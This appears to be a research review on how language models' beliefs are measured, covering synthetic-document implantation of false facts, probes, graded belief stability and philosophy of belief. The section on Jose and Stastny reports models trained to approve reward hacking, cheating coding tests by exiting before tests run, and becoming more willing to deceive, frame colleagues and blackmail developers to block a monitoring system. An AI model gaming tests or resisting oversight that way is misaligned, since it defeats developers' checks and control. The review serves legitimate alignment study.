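When the researchers trained a model only on paraphrases of the description, it did about as well on direct questions as a model trained on varied documents, but much worse on indirect ones. Rewording a direct question many times would not have revealed this difference.

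Training on so many documents about one subject can also make a model bring up that subject too readily. For example, a model trained on a false story about a drug for the nerve disease ALS might mention the drug when a user asks about careers in health policy. The researchers reduced this effect by mixing in the web documents and by putting a fixed tag at the top of every synthetic document, so that the model learned to raise the subject mainly when the tag was present. These measures had little effect on belief depth. But *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which also used the cake fact, reports that mixing in ordinary text or using fewer documents can affect how far a model accepts the implanted fact.

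An implanted fact of this kind is highly accessible, in something like Fazio's sense, but its accessibility does not show that the model takes it to be true. Slocum and colleagues told models they had recently learned something false and asked what it was, then repeated the test with "something true" in place of "something false". The models named the implanted subject about equally often in both cases.

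### Scrutiny, critique and debate

To test robustness, the researchers first told each model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. This barely affected models trained on synthetic documents, but prompted models often went back to giving the true answer. When asked about the Kansas vote, the model trained on documents still said the amendment had passed, while the prompted and edited models correctly said that voters had defeated it.

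Next, the researchers showed the models a passage that assumed the false fact and asked what was wrong with it. Models trained on documents usually failed to find the error unless the fact was egregiously false. The model trained on the inverse-cube law used that law to solve physics problems but correctly called it false when asked to critique a text that stated it.

This model seems to have kept two incompatible associations, one from the synthetic documents and one from the large amount of ordinary physics in its earlier training data. The question determined which one produced the answer. The critique request implies that the passage contains an error, so it might make a model reject some true statements too. But models still affirmed more plausible implanted facts after the same request, so its wording can't fully explain the result.

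The cake fact, which is also egregious, held up well when a model reasoned for longer. The researchers implanted it and five other facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning, and tried four ways of extending that reasoning. In one example, the model noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F. Across the six facts, reasoning for up to 1,200 tokens made almost no difference, and the model switched between the implanted and true answers partway through in at most 10% of cases. The researchers suggest that current training may not teach models to question what they already accept.

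The more plausible a fact was to the original model, the more successfully training implanted it. The researchers measured plausibility by the probability the model gave to the false answer on multiple-choice questions and by the model's own rating. The first measure accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between facts on most tests, and the second for much less. This resembles Bassili's finding that operative measures predict better than self-reports.

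In the debates, Claude argued against the implanted fact for four turns. Models trained on documents usually stuck to the fact and often tried to persuade Claude, while prompted models often gave in. However, some of Claude's arguments were poor. In a debate about Kansas, Claude objected that a margin of 52% to 48% was too narrow to have such immediate legal effects, but this gives little reason to think the amendment had lost.

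Better evidence had a much larger effect. When the researchers simulated a web search that returned a detailed account of the truth, the model's belief in the implanted facts dropped substantially. But for most kinds of fact, a search result supporting the falsehood moved the original model about as far towards it. The models were therefore responding to authoritative documents in general. A person might reasonably do the same with an unfamiliar subject, but the original model already knew that many of these claims were false.

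The researchers also checked whether the models trained on documents were only pretending. They told the original model to pretend that a fact was true, and it did well on direct questions but badly when told to scrutinize its reasoning. In situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm, it gave up the subtle and before-cutoff facts much more often than the models trained on documents did. Those models were therefore doing something different from following an instruction to pretend.

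### What the probes detect

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. If *h* is the list of activations at the end of a statement, a linear probe calculates

P(true) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where σ turns log-odds into a probability. The researchers choose *w* and *b* so that the probe separates statements they know to be true from statements they know to be false.

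Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 simple statements about what category something belongs to, for example that a named business is a company (true) or an artist (false). They applied the probe to the implanted facts. A fact passed only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the original, true statement as false.

Most of the implanted facts, all but the most egregious, passed the probe test whether the researchers had used prompting or synthetic documents. But prompted models often gave up the same facts under scrutiny. An ordinary probe may partly detect what the prompt presents as true, which the next instruction can change. Consistent with this, when the researchers told the models to scrutinize what they had learned, the probe's readings fell more in the prompted models than in those trained on synthetic documents.

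The adversarial probe was a stricter test. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 more facts that they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements about 59 of these 60 facts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact. If implanted falsehoods share anything that distinguishes them from truths, such a probe has a good chance of detecting it.

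The adversarial probe detected most of the false facts, even those that models defended in debate. It missed every after-cutoff fact implanted with documents and three of the five before-cutoff facts. Slocum and colleagues take a high probe error rate as a sign that the model really believes the fact.

A low error rate for the probe does not show that the model disbelieves an implanted fact. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text, and the probe seems to have relied partly on how normal or hypothetical a statement appeared, so it may have detected the documents' style. Including true facts implanted in the same way should have limited this problem, because a synthetic style was then no longer a reliable sign of falsehood.

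### Behavior and probes can disagree

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) adapted these tests to models playing historical figures. For example, a model playing Darwin would accept that an invisible "ether" carries light waves, as scientists of his time did. The researchers made it look as though the model had just stated such a claim, then replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. They used a probe to measure how far each kind of training had moved the false claims on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

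| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 14.2% | 34.5% | +0.05 |
| Extended character training | 62.3% | 70.1% | +0.12 |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% | +0.28 |

The extended training used a written account of the character's outlook and had the model describe itself in character. This training made the model defend the claims much more often, but it moved the probe's reading only about an eighth of the way from false to true.

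Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. The model in the last row was not playing a character, and Sturgeon and colleagues tested it on different falsehoods. Its probe figure comes from the falsehoods about historical evils, such as denials of atrocities. The model defended its falsehoods slightly less often than the character-trained model, but its probe reading moved more than twice as far. The comparison is rough because the subject matter differs, but it gives no reason to assume that a model that firmly defends a claim also represents it as true.

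### An implanted belief about reward hacking

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether an implanted belief also affects what a model learns later. Their test case was reward hacking, scoring well on a task by exploiting the way it is graded. Models that learn to do this in training can become misaligned more broadly and may, for example, help malicious users or undermine human oversight. Earlier researchers found they could prevent this broader misalignment by stating in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable in this case.

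Jose and Stastny tried to give the model the same idea in advance. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as good behavior because it helps developers find and fix flaws. Approval of reward hacking is an attitude, but the documents also contained many factual claims, such as that AI companies had set up programs to encourage it.

They then measured belief depth with eleven tests, most of them adapted from Slocum and colleagues. These included practical tasks, self-critique and a four-turn debate, but no probes. The trained model expressed the implanted belief more than the original model did on every test. It also judged examples of reward hacking more favorably, whether they appeared to be its own work or came from another model.

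Jose and Stastny then trained the models on 103 programming problems whose tests contained deliberate errors. A model could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before any test ran. They scored misalignment from 0 to 1 by averaging ten measures, including deception of users and willingness to frame a colleague.

The model with the belief became more misaligned than models without it. Four training runs with the belief had final scores of 0.37 to 0.55, and five runs without it had final scores of 0.25 to 0.36. If the belief had no effect, the four runs with it would have the four highest scores only 1 time in 126 (*p* = 0.008). If the belief had worked like the statement in the training prompt, the model should have learned to hack without becoming misaligned.

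Part of the gap existed before the model learned to hack, because the documents alone made it much more likely to use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a monitoring system. Without that test, the average score rose from 0.298 to 0.432 with the implanted belief and from 0.265 to 0.298 without it, so the increase was still about four times as large with the belief.

A second experiment showed that synthetic documents can steer later learning in the intended direction. Researchers first trained a model on about 19,000 documents stating that AI systems that reward hack also tend to judge actions by their consequences. When this model then learned to reward hack, it cited consequences as reasons for its ethical judgments much more often. Learning to reward hack had no such effect on the original model.

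Jose and Stastny think the difference is that the second set of documents created a new association, whereas the first had to override an old one between reward hacking and bad behavior. Thousands of documents discussing reward hacking and bad behavior together may even have strengthened the old association. If so, the model is a little like the one that learned the inverse-cube law, because the new material changed many of its answers without removing what it had learned before.

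Alternatively, the documents may have taught a slightly different belief from the one the experiment needed. The example document praises AI systems that find loopholes and report them to their developers, while the programming problems rewarded cheating without any report. A model could approve of the first and still treat the second as misconduct. The trained model did, however, view its own cheating more favorably than the original model did. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that documents about the specific hacks might have worked better, and that they tested only one model and one set of problems.

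### Belief or successful training?

The generality tests correspond fairly closely to impact, since they measure whether a fact guides the model's behavior and affects how it handles other information. The robustness tests cover resistance, one part of durability. The closest test of persistence, the other part, would be whether a belief survives further training, but Jose and Stastny measured only how it affected later learning. The probes have no counterpart in the definition of a strong attitude.

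The fact that a claim was implanted by training is a weak reason to doubt that the model believes it. The model also learned the correct temperature for baking cakes through training, and people learn much of what they believe from books and teachers. A better reason for doubt is that the training may have produced the tested behavior without the other effects a belief should have, as seems to have happened with reward hacking.

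The quality of the evidence also mattered strangely little. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on belief in the others, although the model could easily recognize the documents as false when asked. Replacing the experts and institutions in the documents with invented ones made no difference. We would doubt the judgment of a person who accepted a claim after reading 40,000 articles labeled as fabricated, even though their belief would be durable.

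The tests become less informative if developers train models to pass them. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a small model to accept any fact that appeared between certain tags in its prompt. After training on 10,000 facts, it acted on new ones without mentioning the prompt in 86% of answers to simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model. They then rewarded it for acting on a fact without saying where it came from. This raised its scores on some tests to the level of a model trained on documents about that fact, though it was still more likely than that model to give way when a user pushed back.

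Sutradhar and Roger note that behavior alone cannot show whether such a model believes the fact or has learned to go along with whatever the tags contain. They therefore checked how strongly its activations pointed towards words such as "false" and "wrong" as it answered. The activations pointed towards these words about as weakly as they did for true statements, which suggests that the model was not internally representing the fact as false. They also warn that rewarding a model for its score on a belief test makes the test harder to trust. Researchers can limit this problem by keeping some tests out of training. A test of how a belief affects later learning may be a good one to keep out, because it would be difficult to train for by accident.

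## Belief stability read from inside the model

Belief-depth tests take many conversations for each fact. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) propose a score called graded belief stability, which researchers can calculate from a model's activations for hundreds of beliefs at once. To score a belief, they take each statement the model accepts or leaves open, assume it is true, and check whether the belief survives. The score is the share of statements under which it does. This is the most direct attempt so far to measure the robustness of a model's beliefs on a scale, and its main ideas come from philosophy, not social psychology.

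### From a threshold to stability

Philosophers disagree about how all-or-nothing belief relates to probability. A simple answer is the Lockean thesis, which Richard Foley named after John Locke. It holds that a rational person believes a statement if and only if they give it a probability above some threshold.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* explains why many philosophers find this unsatisfactory. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and a fair lottery has 100 tickets, one of which will win. Each ticket has a 0.99 probability of losing, so the person believes of each ticket that it will lose. If people should also believe whatever follows from their beliefs, this person must believe that all the tickets will lose, even though they know that one will win.

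Beliefs that pass a threshold can also be fragile. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.6 that Alice owns a certain Ford, 0.3 that Bob does, and 0.1 that neither does. With a threshold of 0.8, this person believes that Alice or Bob owns the car. If they then learn that Alice doesn't own it, a possibility they had never ruled out, the probability that Alice or Bob owns it falls to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, and they lose the belief.

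The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, in *The Humean Thesis on Belief*, proposes that belief is a *stably* high degree of belief. The name refers to David Hume, who described belief as a steady idea as well as a vivid one. On this view, a rational person believes *A* if and only if

P(*A* | *B*) > *s* for every *B* that the person does not disbelieve

Here P(*A* | *B*) is the probability of *A* if *B* is true, and *s* is at least one half. With *s* = 0.8, the belief about the Ford fails this test, and so does the belief that ticket 1 will lose. The person hasn't ruled out that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2, and in that case ticket 1 has only an even chance of losing. The same is true of every other ticket, so someone who follows Leitgeb's rule doesn't believe of any ticket that it will lose, and the paradox doesn't arise.

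How strict the rule is depends on what *B* can be. If *B* can only be a statement with a probability of 1, Leitgeb shows, the rule reduces to the Lockean thesis. If *B* can be any statement with a probability above zero, people can believe only what they are certain of. Letting *B* be any statement the person does not disbelieve is a compromise between the two.

Several philosophers think even the compromise is too demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Eric Raidl and Niels Skovgaard-Olsen, who consider stability a better condition for knowledge than for belief. *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* argues that the theory may leave people with too few beliefs for real life. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) denies that rational belief must be stable in anything like Leitgeb's sense.

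Dies and colleagues avoid part of this dispute because they identify a model's beliefs without using stability, then measure how stable each one is. This is closer to the Humean thesis than to Leitgeb's earlier stability rule. Mierzewski (2025) explains in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* that the earlier rule derives a person's beliefs from their probabilities and a threshold, whereas the Humean thesis only restricts which combinations of beliefs and probabilities are rational.

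### Building the measure

The researchers used three sets of short statements about where cities are, what drugs treat and what words mean. Some were true, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", and some were false. Others were about things that do not exist, like a city called Norminsk in a country called Jamoates.

They trained a probe on a model's activations to classify each statement as true, false or neither, and used a separate set of statements to convert its raw scores into probabilities. They then applied it to the remaining quarter of the statements. For each one, the probe gives three probabilities that add up to 1. The model counts as believing the statement if "true" has the highest probability, disbelieving it if "false" does, and suspending judgment if "neither" does. A false statement can therefore count as a belief if the probe classifies it as true.

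For each model and subject, the belief threshold *t* is the lowest probability of "true" that the probe gives to any statement the model believes. A single borderline statement therefore sets the threshold for all the model's other beliefs on that subject. Across models and subjects, *t* ranged from 0.357 to 0.557. It can be below one half because "true" can be the most probable of the three categories with little more than a third of the probability.

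Next, the researchers combined every belief *P* with every other statement *x* that the model did not disbelieve, in sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*." They applied a second probe, trained on 6,750 sentences of the same form, to these combinations. Each training sentence had the same label as *P* if *x* was true or neither, and the label "neither" if *x* was false. The researchers used the second probe's probability of "true" as the estimate of P(*P* | *x*).

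The graded stability of a belief is then

γ(*P*) = (number of *x* for which P(*P* | *x*) > *t*) / (number of *x*)

where *x* ranges over everything the model believes or suspends judgment on, apart from *P* itself. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, had 628 beliefs about cities and 1,211 statements to combine with each, which makes 760,508 sentences. The whole study used about 29.7 million.

The graded score distinguishes a belief that fails with one *x* from a belief that fails with nearly all of them. The all-or-nothing version classes both as unstable because it requires γ to be exactly 1.

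### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Suppose a model believes that Lyon is in France and that Basel is in Switzerland, each with a probability of 0.90, and its threshold is 0.50. Each belief has ten conditioning statements, and the table gives the probability of the belief if each statement is true.

| Conditioning statement | Lyon is in France | Basel is in Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
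| The other of the two beliefs | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Osaka is in Japan | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Lima is in Peru | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Geneva is in Switzerland | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Mulhouse is in France | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Freiburg is in Germany | 0.86 | **0.46** |
| Velmora is in Tarsinia (invented places) | 0.71 | **0.44** |
| Lyon is in Switzerland | **0.31** | 0.77 |
| Basel is in Germany | 0.82 | **0.12** |
| Basel is in France | 0.85 | **0.15** |
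| **Stability** | **0.9** | **0.6** |

The bold figures in the rows are below the threshold. The belief about Lyon survives nine of the ten statements and the belief about Basel survives six, although the model assigns both the same probability.

A model that believes Basel is in Switzerland should drop that belief when it assumes that Basel is in Germany or France, because those statements contradict it. A perfectly logical person with the same belief would disbelieve both statements, so Leitgeb's rule would leave them out of the set. But the probe classifies each statement separately, so a contradictory statement can stay in the set. Part of a low score may therefore come from inconsistency among the model's beliefs.

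The statements about Freiburg and Velmora, by contrast, give no reason to doubt where Basel is. Most of the real comparisons used similarly irrelevant statements. The city data contain about 5,500 true and false statements about 1,400 cities, roughly four per city, so nearly all the conditioning statements for any belief concern other places. Llama 3.1 70B suspended judgment on almost half of the conditioning statements, and most of those were presumably about invented places. In practice, the score tests whether irrelevant context disturbs a belief more than it tests whether the belief survives counterevidence.

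Every training sentence in which *P* was true and *x* was not false had the label "true". A probe that had learned this rule perfectly would give nearly every true belief a stability of 1, so lower scores arise mainly where the probe departs from the rule. The added context may have made the model's own representation of *P* less clear, or the probe may have decoded that representation incorrectly. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence from the model's behavior.

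### Results for twelve models

Dies and colleagues tested 12 instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The table gives medians across models, except in the second row, where they are across pairs of models.

| | Cities | Medicine | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in stability that belief probability explains | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
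| Correlation between two models in the unexplained part | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Average stability | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Distance from coherent probabilities | 0.015 | 0.052 | 0.062 |

The first row shows whether stability adds anything to belief probability. The researchers fitted a curve to four-fifths of the beliefs to predict each belief's stability from its probability, then tested it on the rest. They repeated this until they had predicted every belief once. The figures are held-out R², the share of the variation in stability among the test beliefs that the curve explained. More probable beliefs tended to be more stable, but over half the variation remained unexplained.

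Some of that remainder could be random measurement error. If all of it were, a belief that was unexpectedly fragile in one model would be no more likely than other beliefs to be unexpectedly fragile in another. But the remainder was positively correlated between models in 99% of pairs, though usually modestly, so it is unlikely to be pure noise. However, the researchers gave every model the same statements and used the same kind of probe on each, so an awkwardly phrased statement might have produced similar errors in all of them. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't rule this out.

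Beliefs about cities had the highest median stability in 11 of the 12 models, all but the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers suggest that facts about cities are clear-cut, while medicine needs specialist knowledge and definitions are often ambiguous. The word data, for example, include "Hoagy is a synonym of an Italian sandwich" as a true statement. Differences in the thresholds do not explain the result, because a higher threshold makes a high score harder to get, and cities had the highest threshold in 11 of the 12 models.

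But the conditioning statements also differed. Llama 3.1 70B suspended judgment on about a third of the statements in medicine, half of those about cities and 60% of those about definitions. The comparison is therefore between three particular collections of statements as much as between three subjects.

Larger models did not consistently have more stable beliefs. Instruction-tuned models had more stable beliefs than their base versions in 28 of 36 comparisons, which included only the beliefs both models shared.

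The last row of the table concerns coherence, or whether the separately measured probabilities are jointly consistent. Under the researchers' rule for conditionals, "Given *x*, *P*" is false only if *P* is false, so it cannot be more likely to be false than *P*. For Llama 3.1 70B, 80.5% of the city pairs broke this requirement, by an average of 0.035. Coherence has four such requirements, and no model met all four in more than 0.21% of pairs on any subject.

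Most violations were small. The distances in the table show the typical change to each probability that would make a pair coherent, between 1.5 and 6.2 percentage points. Even a small correction can affect a stability score, though, because moving a belief from 0.51 to 0.49 takes it below a threshold of 0.50. The researchers also checked each pair only on its own, so a model's beliefs may not fit together as a whole even if each pair is nearly coherent.

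### Challenging beliefs of equal probability

If the scores only reflected errors by the probe, they should have little to do with what a model says when someone questions it. To test this, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had almost the same probability but different stability. Each combination of model and subject had between 276 and 356 pairs. The average gap in probability within a pair was at most 0.006, while the average gap in stability ranged from 0.07 to 0.30.

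They first asked the model whether each statement was true or false, and kept only pairs for which both answers agreed with the probe. They then challenged each answer three times, using prompts such as "Are you sure about that? Could you check your answer again?" that contained no argument or new information. Both beliefs in a pair got the same challenges in the same order.

Let *u*₀ be the probability the model gave to its first answer, and *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ the probability it gave to that same answer after each challenge. The movement score is

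*M* = (|*u*₁ − *u*₀| + |*u*₂ − *u*₁| + |*u*₃ − *u*₂|) / 3

The score counts rises in probability as well as falls. A model whose probability goes from 0.90 to 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 scores 0.10, and so does one whose probability goes from 0.60 to 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, although the first is becoming less confident and the second more confident. Neither has changed its answer. A high score therefore shows that the challenges affected the model, but not that it abandoned the belief.

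In each of the three subjects, the less stable beliefs moved more on average in 10 of 12 models. The differences were mostly small. The median difference was 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for medicine and 0.022 for definitions, or about one to three percentage points per challenge.

Many of the individual results were also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in 11 of the 36 settings, entirely below zero in one, and included zero in the other 24. If stability made no difference, chance would produce about one interval entirely above zero, so the association is probably real in some models. The negative result came from Llama 3.2 3B on cities, where the more stable beliefs moved more.

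Of the 11 clear results, six came from Gemma models, four from Mistral models, one from a Qwen model and none from Llama models. The two largest models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, had no clear result on any subject, and neither did the newest, Mistral Small 3.1. There is therefore no good evidence yet that the association holds in larger or more recent models. Perhaps these three models barely responded to such mild challenges, which would leave little change for stability to predict.

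The matching may also have left a confound. Dies and colleagues matched beliefs on the probe's probability, but not on the probability of the model's first answer. As in the oil survey, the same shift in log-odds changes a lopsided answer by fewer percentage points. If less stable beliefs tended to start with less lopsided answers, they would move by more percentage points even if the challenge shifted both kinds of belief equally in log-odds. Researchers could check this by also matching on the first answer's probability, or by measuring movement in log-odds.

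### How far the scores depend on the method

The researchers repeated their analysis using another estimate of P(*P* | *x*). They trained a probe on sentences of the form "*x* and *P*" to assign a probability to each of the nine combinations of true, false and neither. They calculated how likely *P* was to be true, leaving out the cases where *x* was false or *P* was neither.

The original method lowers a belief's stability when probability shifts from "true" to "neither", but the alternative estimator does not count this shift. With the alternative, most beliefs had a stability close to 1 and the differences between subjects shrank. The two methods still ranked a model's beliefs in a similar order, with median correlations of 0.71 to 0.81. Less stable beliefs moved more under challenge in 26 of the 36 settings, compared with 30 under the original method. Agreement between models on which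 city beliefs were unexpectedly fragile almost disappeared, with a median correlation of 0.05.

The alternative was meant to measure robustness to context, but it was itself sensitive to wording. Changing "*x* and *P*" to "*P* and *x*" altered both the conditional probabilities and the stability scores, although the two sentences mean the same thing.

The results also depended on the choice of probe. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, gave broadly similar results. A simpler probe, which compares the average activations for each category, separated the subjects less clearly and showed a weaker, less consistent link with behavior. Dies and colleagues attribute this to the simpler probe having originally been designed to distinguish only true from false.

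A stability score of 0.88 therefore means little on its own. The ranking of one model's beliefs under a single method is more trustworthy. Such a ranking could be used to find which of a model's beliefs about medicine are most fragile, but comparing its scores with those from a different probe would be a mistake.

The statements were also much simpler than most of what people discuss with a chatbot. Each followed a fixed template and made a single claim with a known answer. The method would be hard to extend to euthanasia or gun control, because the probes are trained on statements that researchers have already labeled true, false or neither. The formula also gives every conditioning statement equal weight, even if it is unrelated to the belief.

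All 12 models were released with open weights between February 2024 and March 2025, and they are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. The method requires a model's activations, so outside researchers cannot apply it to models whose weights are private.

Dies and colleagues describe graded stability as something to measure rather than optimize. A false belief that survived all counterevidence would score very high. Training a model to raise its scores might teach it to ignore whatever came after the word "Given", including good reasons to revise a belief. The researchers say future experiments will need to vary how relevant and reliable the new information is, and how strongly it supports a change of view, to distinguish harmful fragility from a proper response to evidence.

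## Whether a graded measure can replace a yes-or-no verdict on belief

Dies and colleagues score stability only for statements they already count as beliefs, so their measure supplements a yes-or-no verdict. A bolder proposal is to replace the verdict with a report of how well an answer holds up under various tests. A more cautious one is to attribute a belief to a model only after its answer has passed those tests.

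The choice depends partly on whether tests on models measure what the human tests measure, and partly on what a belief is.

### Human measures and their counterparts in models

Most measures of attitude strength have some counterpart in language models, though several are loose:

| Measure | In people | In language models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | Time taken to answer | Answer margin, length of reasoning, or the layer at which a probe can read the answer | None of these is a direct measure of speed |
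| Certainty | Rating of how sure the person feels | Stated confidence | The rating is generated text and changes with the prompt |
| Extremity | Distance of a rating from neutral | The same for evaluations; for beliefs, distance of the probability from 0.5 | A model's answer probability depends on the wording |
| Stability over time | Same question months apart | Same question in separate conversations, or before and after further training | A model's parameters don't change between conversations |
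| Resistance | Change of attitude after a counterargument | Change of answer after an objection or argument | A model can start afresh for every challenge |
| Effect on behavior | Votes, purchases, donations | Advice, code and estimates that depend on the claim | Researchers usually set the tasks themselves |

Latency is the hardest measure to match in a language model, because a standard model does roughly the same amount of computation for each word fragment it writes. The time a user waits therefore depends mostly on the hardware and the length of the answer.

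The answer margin is the gap in log-probability between a model's two most likely answers. *Consider, Then Choose* provides some evidence for this measure, since more probable answers changed less often when the options were shuffled. But the margin resembles attitude extremity more than response speed, because it measures how far the model is from being undecided.

Length of reasoning is closer to what response time is supposed to measure. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue that people take longer to infer something than to retrieve it from memory. Someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets should confirm it faster than the claim that there are fewer than 127. They also warn against relying on absolute times. Recalling a password for a rarely used website may take longer than working out whether there are more atoms in the universe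 than presidents named Bush, even though only the password is in memory.

A model may reason at length because it is working out an answer it hasn't learned, or because it writes a lot whatever the question. Slocum and colleagues found that making a model reason for longer hardly affected its implanted beliefs. However, they set the length of the reasoning themselves, so their result doesn't show whether the answers a model reaches quickly are also the most durable.

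The remaining candidate is the layer. A model processes text in a series of steps called layers, and a probe can read its activations at any of them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) cites a finding by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark that probes work better at later layers as sentences become logically more complex. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to a person who judges "A and B" by first judging A, then B, then the combination. The layer may therefore indicate how much processing a statement needs, but this finding does not show that it is related to durability. A better test would take equally complex statements and check whether those a probe can read at earlier layers also survive more challenges.

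Most human studies also compare different people on one issue, such as the attitudes of fast and slow answerers toward Reagan, while most model studies compare whole models, or statements within one model. This can change the results even when the measures are the same. Suppose one model is confident about everything and never backs down, while another is hesitant about everything and always backs down. Confidence would predict resistance perfectly across the two models but would not predict it within either one.

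Attributing a particular belief to a particular model requires comparing statements within that model. Human research offers less guidance on this, with exceptions such as Fazio's adjective experiments, which compared different objects for the same person. Comparisons between models are also limited because many models come from the same few developers and learned from similar text, so thirteen models are much less informative than thirteen people chosen at random.

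### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

The best philosophical case for replacing the verdict comes from dispositional theories, which hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, react and reason in certain ways. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, gives the example of believing that there is beer in the fridge. A person with this belief tends to say so when asked, to go to the fridge when they want a beer, to conclude that there is beer in the house, and to feel surprised if the fridge is empty. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, but the more of them a person has, and the more central they are, the more appropriate it is to say that the person has the belief.

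Some people have only part of the pattern. One of Schwitzgebel's examples is Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies this to a friend, but is frightened and suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in certain moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes. Schwitzgebel thinks that someone could know everything about Geraldine and still be unable to classify her as believing or not believing that her son smokes. He calls such cases "in-between".

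Geraldine is quite confident of one thing at lunch and of the opposite at two in the morning, so it would not help to say that she gives the statement a probability of 0.6. The best description lists what she says, feels and does in different circumstances. Her case therefore supports replacing the verdict with a profile of several scores, and it counts against a single number almost as much as against a yes or no. The model whose answers about goldfish change depending on the question is a similar case.

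A person can lack some of the dispositions that usually go with a belief and still hold it. If mentioning the beer in the fridge would set off a bomb, a person's silence is no evidence that they think the fridge is empty. Schwitzgebel calls this an excused deviation, and he doubts that any explicit rule can separate excused deviations from those that count against the belief. Scoring language models raises the same problem. A model that declines to discuss a disputed election because its developer told it to may still have a settled answer, and counting each refusal as a failure would then make its score too low.

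In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel applies the theory to language models. He thinks genuine belief also involves conscious experience, such as the feeling of surprise at an empty fridge, so he proposes a substitute term, "belief" with an asterisk, for the behavioral part alone. A model has this kind of belief in a statement if it

- consistently affirms the statement when asked about it;
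- often brings the statement in where it is relevant to something else;
- rarely denies it or claims not to know;
- draws the obvious conclusions from it;
- keeps these dispositions fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against the statement.

These conditions closely match the tests researchers already run, from paraphrases to debates. All are matters of degree, and Schwitzgebel rejects any rigid cutoff. In early 2025 he found that ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs, sometimes preferred eggs, and sometimes refused to choose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, answered iron and then, a few lines later, cobalt. Neither model seemed to have a stable answer. But he considers it reasonable to say that ChatGPT knows Paris is the capital of France, and he recommends attributing a belief whenever the attribution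 is good enough for the purpose at hand.

Many philosophers leave conscious experience out of their dispositional theories, and on those theories the asterisk is unnecessary. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls these theories "narrow" and those that include experience "wide". It concludes that almost all the theories it surveys suggest that language agents (programs that use a language model to plan and act) can have beliefs.

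Daniel Dennett's view leads to a similar conclusion for different reasons. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, describes it as the view that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it is a useful way to explain and predict its behavior. Dennett didn't think this makes beliefs fictional, because the attributions work only where they pick out real patterns in that behavior.

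If prediction is the standard, experiments can help decide whether a graded profile should replace the verdict. A profile describes a model better than "it believes this" if it better predicts what the model will do next. The evidence so far is modest, since Dies and colleagues' stability scores were associated with only small differences in how models reacted to challenges. A yes-or-no verdict is also sometimes enough. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, a robot nursing assistant either knows which drawer the pills are in and goes straight to it, or doesn't know and has to search.

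Shevlin favors describing belief along several dimensions, such as how far a state responds to evidence and how freely it combines with other beliefs in reasoning. He cites Capgras delusion, in which a patient is convinced that an impostor has replaced a close relative. Patients often hold the delusion strongly, but they don't fit its consequences into their wider picture of the world, for example by explaining who made the switch and why. The delusion would count as a very strong belief if measured only by its resistance to change, but as a weak one if measured by its effect on other reasoning.

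### Belief as a stored representation

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum defend the opposing view, representationalism, on which believing something means standing in a particular relation to a mental representation that people store in memory and use in reasoning. Schwitzgebel objects that this makes belief all-or-nothing, since a representation is either in the mind or not. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that a person's inconsistent behavior can come from how the mind stores and retrieves representations.

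People may store beliefs in separate fragments that contradict one another. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that a certain railroad ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. On this account, a mother named Geraldine believes both that her son smokes and that he doesn't, and different situations bring up different beliefs. Accessibility comes in degrees, because a person can retrieve a representation more or less easily, in more or fewer circumstances, and with more or less effect on what they do.

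A representationalist can accept every score in a robustness profile and deny that the scores measure degrees of belief. On this view, a model either has a belief or doesn't, and only its access to the belief varies. For example, the model in which Slocum and colleagues implanted an inverse-cube law of gravity might have two contradictory beliefs, and a middling average score would hide both.

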